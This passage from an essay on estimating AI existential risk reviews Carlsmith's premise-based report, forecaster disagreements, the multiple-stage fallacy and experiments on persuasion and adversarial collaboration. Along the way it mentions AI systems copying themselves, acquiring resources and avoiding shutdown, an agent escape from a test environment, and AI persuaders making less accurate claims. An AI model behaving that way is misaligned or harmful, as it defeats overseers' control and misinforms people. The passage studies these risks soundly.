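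In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate was now above 10%, but he gave no explanation and no new numbers for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about. Barnett (2023), in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, wasn't sure whether Carlsmith had met new arguments or had come to think the old ones were stronger. Carlsmith may have revised the fifth premise. Nate Soares, who was running Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, had argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be able to kill everyone. In his replies, Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he was thinking about revising that premise. But to get the total above 10% by that change alone, he would have had to raise the premise's probability from 40% to about 78%, so he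 probably changed his mind about other premises too.

Readers can still revise the probabilities themselves. Someone who thinks in late 2026 that AI agents have made the first premise practically certain can set it to 100%, which raises the product to 7.9%. She should then reconsider the third premise, because Carlsmith's 40% rested partly on the idea that fifty years is a long time to learn to control AI systems' objectives. If APS systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had much less time, and 40% may be too low.

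### Twelve reviewers of the same report

Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to read the report and then answer a set of questions, using the form in Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021). Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects the twelve reviews that the reviewers let him publish. Four of these reviewers (Levinstein, Tarsney, Thorstad and Wallace) are philosophers, and most of the others worked on AI or its risks. The table gives their probabilities, in per cent, for the six premises in order.

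| | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment hard | 4. $1 trillion damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
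| *Carlsmith* | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | n/a | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | n/a | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
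| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The highest overall estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. Even without the bottom two rows, the highest is about 190 times the lowest. The reviewers still disagreed after reading the report. It may have brought their views somewhat closer together, but nobody recorded what they thought before they read it.

The premises show where Carlsmith and Thorstad disagreed. Thorstad's overall estimate is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. The third premise accounts for a factor of 400 and the fifth for a factor of 80. The first slightly narrows the gap, because Thorstad thought APS systems more likely than Carlsmith did. Thorstad wanted a stronger argument that AI systems with many different goals would all have reason to seek power, and he doubted that any loss of power would be permanent. Two people who knew only each other's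 overall estimates could spend a long time arguing about when advanced AI will arrive before discovering that they disagreed mainly about other premises.

Wallace and the anonymous engineer both ended up at 2% for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thought there was only a 10% chance that anyone could build APS systems by 2070, but thought a trillion dollars of damage very likely if they arrived and proved hard to align. The engineer gave the first a 90% chance and the second only 10%, partly because smaller accidents would give people a chance to correct their mistakes. If APS systems appeared next year, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17%, given his other answers, while the engineer's would rise only from 2.3% to 2.5%. A reader of the table can therefore partly predict how each would respond to news, which she could not do from the 2% alone.

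Some of the differences may come from misunderstandings. Soares said he had used his own category of dangerous AI, which did not quite match Carlsmith's definition, and that this might explain some of the apparent disagreement. The anonymous computer scientist may have misread the last premise. Carlsmith acknowledged that his wording was too loose for a forecasting contest.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, and Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports the results. Their overall median was 1%. Their medians for the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) were all higher than Carlsmith's, so their lower total did not come from thinking dangerous AI was further off or easier to align. Their medians for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%) were all lower than his. Multiplied together,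 their medians for the first three premises are about twice as high as his, and those for the last three are about fifty times lower.

Carlsmith moved only a little towards the forecasters. Their written arguments mostly did not persuade him, and he considered the sixth premise largely a question of ethics. He also suspected that successful forecasters' greatest advantage is in how they weigh well-known considerations, which is harder to argue about. If so, two people can use the premises to find where they disagree, but may still be unable to explain why they weigh the same facts differently.

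### The multiple-stage fallacy

Chains of premises encourage a mistake that Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which Trump went on to win.

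Carlsmith warns that breaking a judgement into premises can mislead in three ways. When people estimate the probability of a later premise, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the overall probability. The conclusion can also be true even if some premises are false.

Multiplying the separate probabilities of several premises can understate a risk when the premises depend on a common factor. Suppose a catastrophe requires three institutions to fail, and you think the people running them are equally likely to be careless or careful. If they are careless, each institution has a 90% chance of failing, and if they are careful, 10%. Taken alone, each institution has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But once the first has failed, the people are probably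 careless, so the chance that the second fails is 82%. If both have failed, the chance that the third fails is 89%. The chance that all three fail is therefore 36.5%, almost three times as high.

Soares suspected that this had happened to Carlsmith. He pointed out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will drift towards 50% for each, which gives an overall probability of 1.6% with six premises and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two. Soares also thought that if the first stages of a prediction come true, the later stages probably will too, for the same reasons.

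Carlsmith expected the objection and included a version with three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to alignment being much harder, and 20% to misaligned systems then causing an existential catastrophe, which multiply to 4.6%. If a reluctance to give high probabilities had been driving his result, halving the number of premises should have raised it. This is weak evidence, though, because he tried to keep his versions consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. The shorter version should have come out slightly higher anyway, since it doesn't require strong incentives, but the difference is within his rounding.

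Soares ran the same test on himself. He got 77% with three premises, predicted that six would give a lower figure, and got 69%. He thought even 77% was probably too low. The difference of eight percentage points is small compared with the gap between him and Carlsmith. Most of that gap comes from their different views about AI and about how competently people will handle it, and would remain if both had used three premises.

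A more serious problem is that the choice of premises determines which outcome requires every premise to hold. In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe requires six things to happen, and humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. Soares reversed this with an argument that humanity will survive only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment is pretty easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and are competent at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these premises 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. (Soares stressed that these were not his own numbers.) Carlsmith replied that survival does not strictly require all three. For example, humanity might survive with less than twenty years to prepare, and the argument leaves out that chance.

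Carlsmith also argued that some claims really do need many things to happen, and that anyone should break these into parts. His example was being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. The parts of other claims have a common cause, and a good argument would make that cause a premise. He said that telling the two kinds of claim apart takes "discriminating taste". Kulveit also used the word "taste" for what Yudkowsky and Christiano could not explain to each other. Choosing premises therefore takes some tacit judgement, even in the most explicit kind of argument.

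A person who doesn't divide her estimate runs the opposite risk, because she may overlook how much has to happen. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, but the second group gave a higher probability. AI Impacts' respondents similarly gave a higher probability when a question named loss of control as the cause of extinction. Listing the steps of a specific story, with a probability beside each, is a good way to notice how many there are.

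### Do the premises produce the credence?

An author may work out her total from the premises, or she may start with a total and choose premises whose probabilities multiply to it, much as people often find reasons for a conclusion they have already reached. She may not know which she has done. Carlsmith's result doubles if 65% becomes 75%, 80% becomes 92% and 40% becomes 46% wherever they appear, and the last premise stays the same. Each new number would have looked as reasonable as the one it replaced.

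In nearly every row of the reviewers' table, the overall estimate equals the product of the premises to within rounding, as it would in either case. Kokotajlo is an exception, since his premises multiply to 44% but he gave 65% overall. He had raised the multiple-stage fallacy in his review, and evidently trusted his overall judgement more than the product. Soares also kept his higher overall estimate after his six premises multiplied to 69%.

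At least some of Carlsmith's probabilities reflect more than the reasons written beside them. He took his number for the first premise from earlier forecasting work at Open Philanthropy and elsewhere, not from anything in the report. He also wrote that he had tried to "hazily incorporate" two general doubts into his probabilities: detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and his friends and colleagues were mostly people who already worried about AI. When he changed his mind in 2022, he published only the total.

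Premises that an author has fitted to her overall estimate can still be useful if she is prepared to be held to them. Carlsmith wrote that he would feel much less worried, at least about the next half-century, if he learned that one or more of his premises were false. Readers can check this later. If researchers found an easy and reliable way to align APS systems and his estimate hardly moved, his worry must have come from something other than the premises. An author who multiplies her premise probabilities and gets a different number from her overall estimate also learns that at least one of the two is wrong, which she would not have learned by writing down only one.

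### Froolow's distributions

If Carlsmith is unsure whether a premise deserves 40% or 60%, a single number leaves that out. Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022, published under the name Froolow) that including this uncertainty makes it much more likely that the risk is low. Heborrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. The usual calculation multiplies several best guesses and arrives at a large expected number of civilisations. But if a coin toss had decided between ten billion civilisations and none, the expected number would be five billion, and nobody should be surprised to see none.

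Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. The questions were adapted from Carlsmith's premises, but they had no 2070 deadline and assumed that somebody invents artificial general intelligence. Multiplying the average answers to each question gave 18.7%. A computer then picked one person's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second and so on, and multiplied them. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more. Bates gave 1.6% as the headline figure and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

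Many results are low because one low answer makes the whole product low, and the other answers can't raise it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%.

The arithmetic is right, but the simulation mixes different people's answers into combinations that no single person gave. Suppose a pessimist answers 90% to each of two questions and an optimist answers 10% to each. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% and 1%, an average of 41%. Mixing their answers in every combination gives 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, an average of 25%. Each 9% result combines a pessimistic answer to one question with an optimistic answer to the other. Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" and did not have a fix. People's views about the premises do seem to be correlated. Soares and Kokotajlo gave high probabilities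 to almost all of them, and Garfinkel gave lower probabilities than Carlsmith to five of the six.

Commenters on the essay also objected to the headline figure. The 1.6% is a geometric average, and the ordinary average of the same simulations is 9.65%. The 18.7% is higher still because Bates had also used geometric averages for the separate questions. In the published version, 7.6% of the results were above 35%. One commenter pointed out that these alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the ordinary average, which is more than 1.6%.

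Bates replied that the spread matters more than any single average, and gave the example of a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells you that houses wired by a man named Smith have a 50% chance and all others have 1%. Your estimate may still be 10%, but now you should find out who did the wiring, because you would sell a Smith house and keep any other. This is a good argument for asking what would separate a high risk from a low one, but it is less clear that the survey does this. The 42 people may disagree because some of them are mistaken, in which case the spread of their answers reflects differences between the respondents and not how AI risk works.

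The simulations are also limited because they all used Carlsmith's structure. Bates had searched for other models with a probability for each step and found only the report and ten of its reviews. If such chains do lead people to underestimate the risk, a method that gives each low answer so much influence will make the problem worse. When Bates merged some of the steps to leave four, very low results became rarer, but the geometric average hardly changed.

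The survey is more useful as a rough measurement of the multiple-stage fallacy, because Bates also asked respondents for the overall probability directly. Their average answer was 23.2%, whereas multiplying the premise probabilities gave 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the direct answer averaged 39.1% and multiplying gave 29.6%. Multiplying therefore lowered the estimate by roughly a fifth to a quarter, in the direction Soares predicted. The true effect may be larger, since the same people gave both kinds of answer and could have adjusted one to match the other. But it would have to be enormously larger to explain why Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed so much.

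### Estimates since 2025

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, divides the question differently, into four ways humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If neither happens, powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people might be able to detect and disable any system that would. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have, the risk is about 6%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is about 66%. Soares could make the same objection here that he made to Carlsmith, since any one of the four is enough for survival.

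Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a set of scenarios instead of a chain of premises, ranging from abundance under an AI that shares human goals to extinction, either straight after an AI takeover or later. They then calculate how much a planner acting for all of humanity should pay to reduce the risk, and find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies spending far more on AI safety than the world does now. If they are right, a government deciding whether to increase that spending doesn't need to know whether the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises should multiply to 5% or 13%.

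## What happens when people read or debate the arguments

Nobody recorded what Carlsmith's reviewers thought before they read his report, but other researchers have asked people about AI risk before and after presenting the arguments. Most of these experiments measure persuasion, or how far people's credence or concern moves. Few test whether people understood the arguments, for example by asking them to restate one or predict what its author would say about a new case.

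### Readers

In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander assigned 3,627 of his readers to one of five essays, according to the last digit of their birth dates. Four of the essays argued that advanced AI could be dangerous, and the fifth was a placebo about whether we live in a simulation. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. The AI essays did better than the placebo, but the differences between the four could have been due to chance. A month later about two-thirds of the effect remained, though only 2,347 of the readers answered the second survey.

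Alexander also asked readers how likely each step in the argument was. Ratings rose by 0.4 points for a superintelligent AI turning hostile, by 0.3 for its defeating humanity, and by 0.2 for human-level AI arriving before 2100. Some of the essays focused on particular steps, and he was a little surprised to find no clear sign that they had raised the ratings for those steps more than for the others. He suggested that people who became more worried in general might have raised every rating, although the data were too noisy to tell. If he was right, the essays persuaded readers of their conclusion more than of the specific reasons for it.

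Some of the half-point increase may also be politeness. Alexander's readers like his writing, and most could probably tell what view an essay on AI risk was meant to promote. He skipped the first survey for half of them so that they would have no earlier answer to raise, and this made no difference. But one commenter pointed out that people can be more willing to agree with someone who is trying to persuade them, whether or not they remember an earlier answer.

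In 2024, AI Impacts tested much shorter arguments on about 570 members of the American public. Participants gave their probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and gave the probability again. Its write-up, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, calls the project a "small and scrappy poll". In the main round of 500 participants, 65% gave the same probability both times, 20% raised theirs and 15% lowered theirs. The average rose by about 1.3%, presumably meaning percentage points.

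One of the eleven arguments was a control. The poll presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising people's probabilities, but people rated it third most compelling. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. So an author learns very little about whether readers understood her argument from hearing that they found it compelling.

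In a small early round of its poll, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The counterarguments may have been good, or people may treat the existence of any reply as a reason for doubt, but the poll cannot distinguish between these explanations.

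The argument from expert opinion did worst, which surprised AI Impacts because advocates use it so often. Participants read that experts put substantial credence, such as 5%, on human extinction. But their own estimates had started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%, and someone at 24% who learns that experts are at 5% has a good reason to lower their estimate. The argument failed to persuade, but it may have communicated the experts' credence rather well, since readers apparently noticed the number and moved towards it.

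Vivid writing can persuade people even when it is less informative. In another experiment, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI risk such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim, and others used statistics to describe the size of the problem. All of them increased concern, but the stories about one victim increased it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Readers would have learned more about the size of the risk from the statistics.

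### Listeners

People at a live event can ask about points they did not follow. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. They gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

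| How much people had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Two people are too few to show that the event made experts less worried. The other eight may not have changed theirs because they already knew the arguments. People also rated their earlier familiarity after the event, so those who had learned a lot from it may have rated themselves lower than they would have beforehand.

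Before the event, newcomers and experts gave similar probabilities. Afterwards, people who had known less tended to give higher ones. So the newcomers moved towards Soares, who had put the risk above 77% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, and away from the people in the room who said they knew the arguments best. Their confidence in their answers also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take the extra confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs rather than just getting confused. But an hour with a persuasive speaker could make people more confident whether or not they had understood him, and nobody had to explain an argument in the survey.

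The audience was also far from typical, because people had chosen to attend an event about a book with an alarming title. Half of the roughly 180 who came are missing from the comparison, and there was no control group or later survey. Soares had a stake in the result, as the speaker and an author of both the book and the paper. The paper acknowledges that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates after hearing the talk, even though the survey was anonymous.

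Experiments on political topics give a cleaner comparison between reading and conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe three experiments from 2025 in which AI models tried to change the opinions of nearly 77,000 British adults. Reading a 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale. Talking to the same model moved opinions 3.6 points more than reading did, making conversation about 50% more persuasive. In the one experiment with a follow-up, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to an earlier model remained after a month.

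The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, so some of their advantage may come from the extra material. Telling the model about the person it was talking to made it only slightly more persuasive, by less than half a point. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies the researchers tried. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so someone could be persuaded by a false claim and end up worse informed.

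Sound facts seem to matter more than who presents them. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that talking with an AI that answers a person's own evidence for a conspiracy theory weakens their belief in it, even if they think the AI is human. An expert on AI risk would find it harder to persuade people this way. Established facts can refute a claim about a past event, but the dispute about superintelligence is largely over what would follow from facts that both sides accept.

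### Four months of argument

Most people in these experiments heard a case from someone who knew more about the subject than they did, or seemed to. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for four months in 2022, the 169 experts and superforecasters could reply to the arguments they heard. They first gave their probabilities privately, then joined teams on an online platform, where they explained their forecasts and commented on each other's. Team members voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the organisers gave the winners cash prizes.

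The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, even though the superforecasters moved further from the experts' original figure. The experts' median was 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and still about 8 times at the end.

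The experts may have lowered their estimates for reasons unrelated to what the superforecasters said. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts might have been responding to news that people were paying more attention to AI safety. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the median would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger thought those who left would probably not have changed their estimates much if they had stayed.

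He read the discussions as they happened and found that their quality varied widely. In some, an expert would say that her forecast came from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. The expert had given her source but no reason to agree with the forecast. Other discussions went better, particularly when one person pointed out a fact that the other had forgotten.

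Several participants blamed the format. One said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the details and had to rely on his own notes. His dozen teammates were mostly anonymous, and many of their explanations looked hastily written. Another had wanted to set up calls to examine people's assumptions, and doubted that such complicated subjects could be discussed adequately in comment threads. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

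The tournament did measure one kind of understanding, by asking participants to predict each other's forecasts. Those who did this best tended to give lower probabilities of extinction from every cause. They evidently knew that others were more worried, but didn't think this was enough reason to become more worried themselves. This doesn't show that their lower probabilities were right, since predicting other people's forecasts takes different skills from predicting what AI will do.

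### Eight weeks with the other side

Critics of the tournament suspected that the two sides had not engaged for long enough, or that the experts had not been the best people to make the case for concern. In April and May 2023, the institute responded with a smaller project, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that they recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Most of the concerned group were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by others in the effective altruism movement.

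The researchers paid participants for up to ten hours a week. The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history. They could also question specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators joined most of the calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

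Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited how governments and the public had responded to the newly released GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another had decided that some of the AI takeovers they feared would not count as existential catastrophes. The sixth gave no explanation. Only the participant who mentioned other species clearly described learning something that bears on the general argument,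 and they may not have learned it from a sceptic. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They concluded that both groups could summarise the other's case well, and the answers mostly support this conclusion. One participant, under the alias Stella, remained in the concerned group but put the sceptical case about as well as a sceptic could. Stella wrote that the case for existential risk relies on long chains of reasoning without direct evidence, and that arguments of this type are often wrong.

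The concerned group's summaries of the sceptics' arguments had gaps, though. Several sceptics argued that 2100 is too soon for AI to be that dangerous, and that there is little reason to be confident it would want to harm people. Rosenberg and colleagues list neither point among the main arguments they drew from those summaries, although one concerned participant praised the point about how long it takes to build AI into an economy. Yet the researchers identify timing and the goals of AI systems as two of the main sources of disagreement.

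The sceptics' summaries also left out the concerned group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, which is how Soares had turned Carlsmith's argument around. They left it out even though their own favourite argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Many of them instead attributed to the concerned group an argument for caution about unlikely disasters, which that group itself used much less. A limit of three arguments may explain some of this, but the researchers accept that there may be a deeper level of understanding than being able to summarise.

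Scholars in other fields have had somewhat more success with adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had taken part in these projects. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. They could learn this by running studies together, but the 22 participants in 2023 could not run a study that would show whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

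### The best crux they found

They could look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The researchers wanted questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two groups closer. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on the most promising ones.

The best question concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. It was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, this question reduced the expected disagreement more than any other. The researchers illustrate this with a typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

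| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in an existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Credence in a catastrophe if it is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Credence in a catastrophe if it is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake and Yael would be further apart after a yes, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all, and closer together after a no. The researchers combined the two forecasts of a yes into a single probability of about 22% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or 21.7 points, one point smaller than now. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and got a reduction of 1.2 points, about 5% of the gap.

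Even that small convergence depends on whose forecast one uses. Yael's present credence is the average of the credences Yael would hold after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely Yael thinks each answer is (0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9). The expected gap stays at 22.7 points if Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes is right, but falls to 20.9 if Blake's 15% is right, because Yael is then more likely to get the reassuring answer. In general, if two people agree on how likely each answer is, neither can expect the answer to narrow the gap in percentage points on average. So the small convergence that the researchers expected comes entirely from Blake and Yael's disagreement about what METR will find.

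The question looks more important when judged by the two groups' median forecasts. The median sceptic gave a yes only a 1% chance, but would raise the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if the answer were yes. The median concerned participant would stay at 25%. A yes would therefore reduce the ratio between their forecasts from 250 to 25, but would narrow the gap only from 24.9 to 24 percentage points.

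The question's deadline is the end of 2030. An escape from a test environment, like the one OpenAI's agents made in July 2026, would not settle it alone, because a project like METR would have to conclude that models have all three abilities. The wording also leaves some doubt about what counts as the third, avoiding being switched off. A model might do this by renting space from several cloud companies and restarting any copy that somebody deletes. Breaking into secure computing centres and hiding there would be much harder, and people who had that in mind might not accept the easier method as grounds for a yes.

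People also disagreed about whether a yes would be bad news. Some concerned participants said it would reassure them, because it would mean evaluators had caught the danger in time. The groups were just as divided over whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. If it did, ten participants would become more worried about a catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their minds. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming. Both groups were split, so a reader who knew only that someone's credence was 25% could not have guessed whether this news would raise or lower it.

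No single question that resolves by 2030 explained more than about 5–10% of the disagreement between the groups. But the researchers did not ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened together. Several together might change a person's view even if no single one would.

### Why the gap stayed open

Much of the disagreement depended on the definition of a catastrophe and the time frame. The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI or its misuse, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in human well-being.

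| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 points |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 points |
| Any of the wider set of bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 points |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 points |

The ratio between the two groups' forecasts shrinks mostly when the outcome is broader, and the gap in percentage points shrinks most when the period is longer. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI able to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields would exist by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Many sceptics thought that such AI would still need people for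 some important tasks, that robots would lag behind, or that governments and companies might choose not to deploy it widely.

The 0.12% figure alone might mislead readers into thinking that the sceptics considered AI safe. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that people who cannot agree on the probabilities may still agree on what to do. But the difference in timing does matter for some decisions, because a government that expects the danger in 2450 can reasonably leave much of the work to its successors.

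Time does not explain everything, because the two groups also started with different worldviews. The sceptics expected slow change, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that such worldviews, which people find hard to put into words, may have mattered more than explicit arguments. Disagreement that persisted for this reason would be consistent with Aumann's theorem, which applies only to people with a common prior.

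"Worldview" can easily become a name for whatever the arguments fail to explain. But if people differ in how fragile they think the world is, those who worry more about AI should also worry more about other dangers. In the tournament, participants with higher estimates for AI did tend to have higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This is not conclusive because, as Karger pointed out, people who expect AI to worsen those dangers would show the same pattern. He wanted to ask people how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, a risk that AI did not affect. If their answers still matched their views on AI risk, the case for a difference in worldview would be much stronger.

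The groups also disagreed about how far to trust an argument with many steps. One of the cruxes was whether, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought about it carefully agreed should work. Both groups gave this a 5% chance. If it happened, the median concerned participant would cut the probability of catastrophe to 2%, and the median sceptic would not change it. The sceptics would change their estimates in response to a demonstration, such as an AI influencing an election on its own initiative. The simpler explanation, which fits their comments elsewhere, is that they give theory little weight, in which case they could fully understand a clear essay and still not change their estimates. They may instead have distrusted the judges, since the concerned group was to choose the experts who would decide whether the solution worked.

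Loyalty to one's own side is a less flattering explanation. For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the median superforecaster's probability of extinction through AI reached 5%, the median sceptic would raise their own from 0.1% to 1%. If at least three of five named alignment researchers, among them Soares, Ngo and Christiano, halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would ignore the change. One explained that these researchers thought so differently from him that he saw little reason to follow them when they changed their minds, since they had not convinced him before.

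Rosenberg and colleagues think people were more likely responding to information than to social pressure. If someone whose reasoning you trust changes her mind, she has probably learned something surprising. The concerned group's answers partly support this, because they would also pay attention to the other side's authorities. Their median probability would be 28% if the superforecasters became more worried and about 17% if they did not. Loyalty alone would not produce that difference, but it could still explain some of the sceptics' indifference to alignment researchers. Testing this would require showing sceptics the same new argument twice, attributed once to an alignment researcher and once to a superforecaster.

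## When an unexplained expert judgement deserves trust

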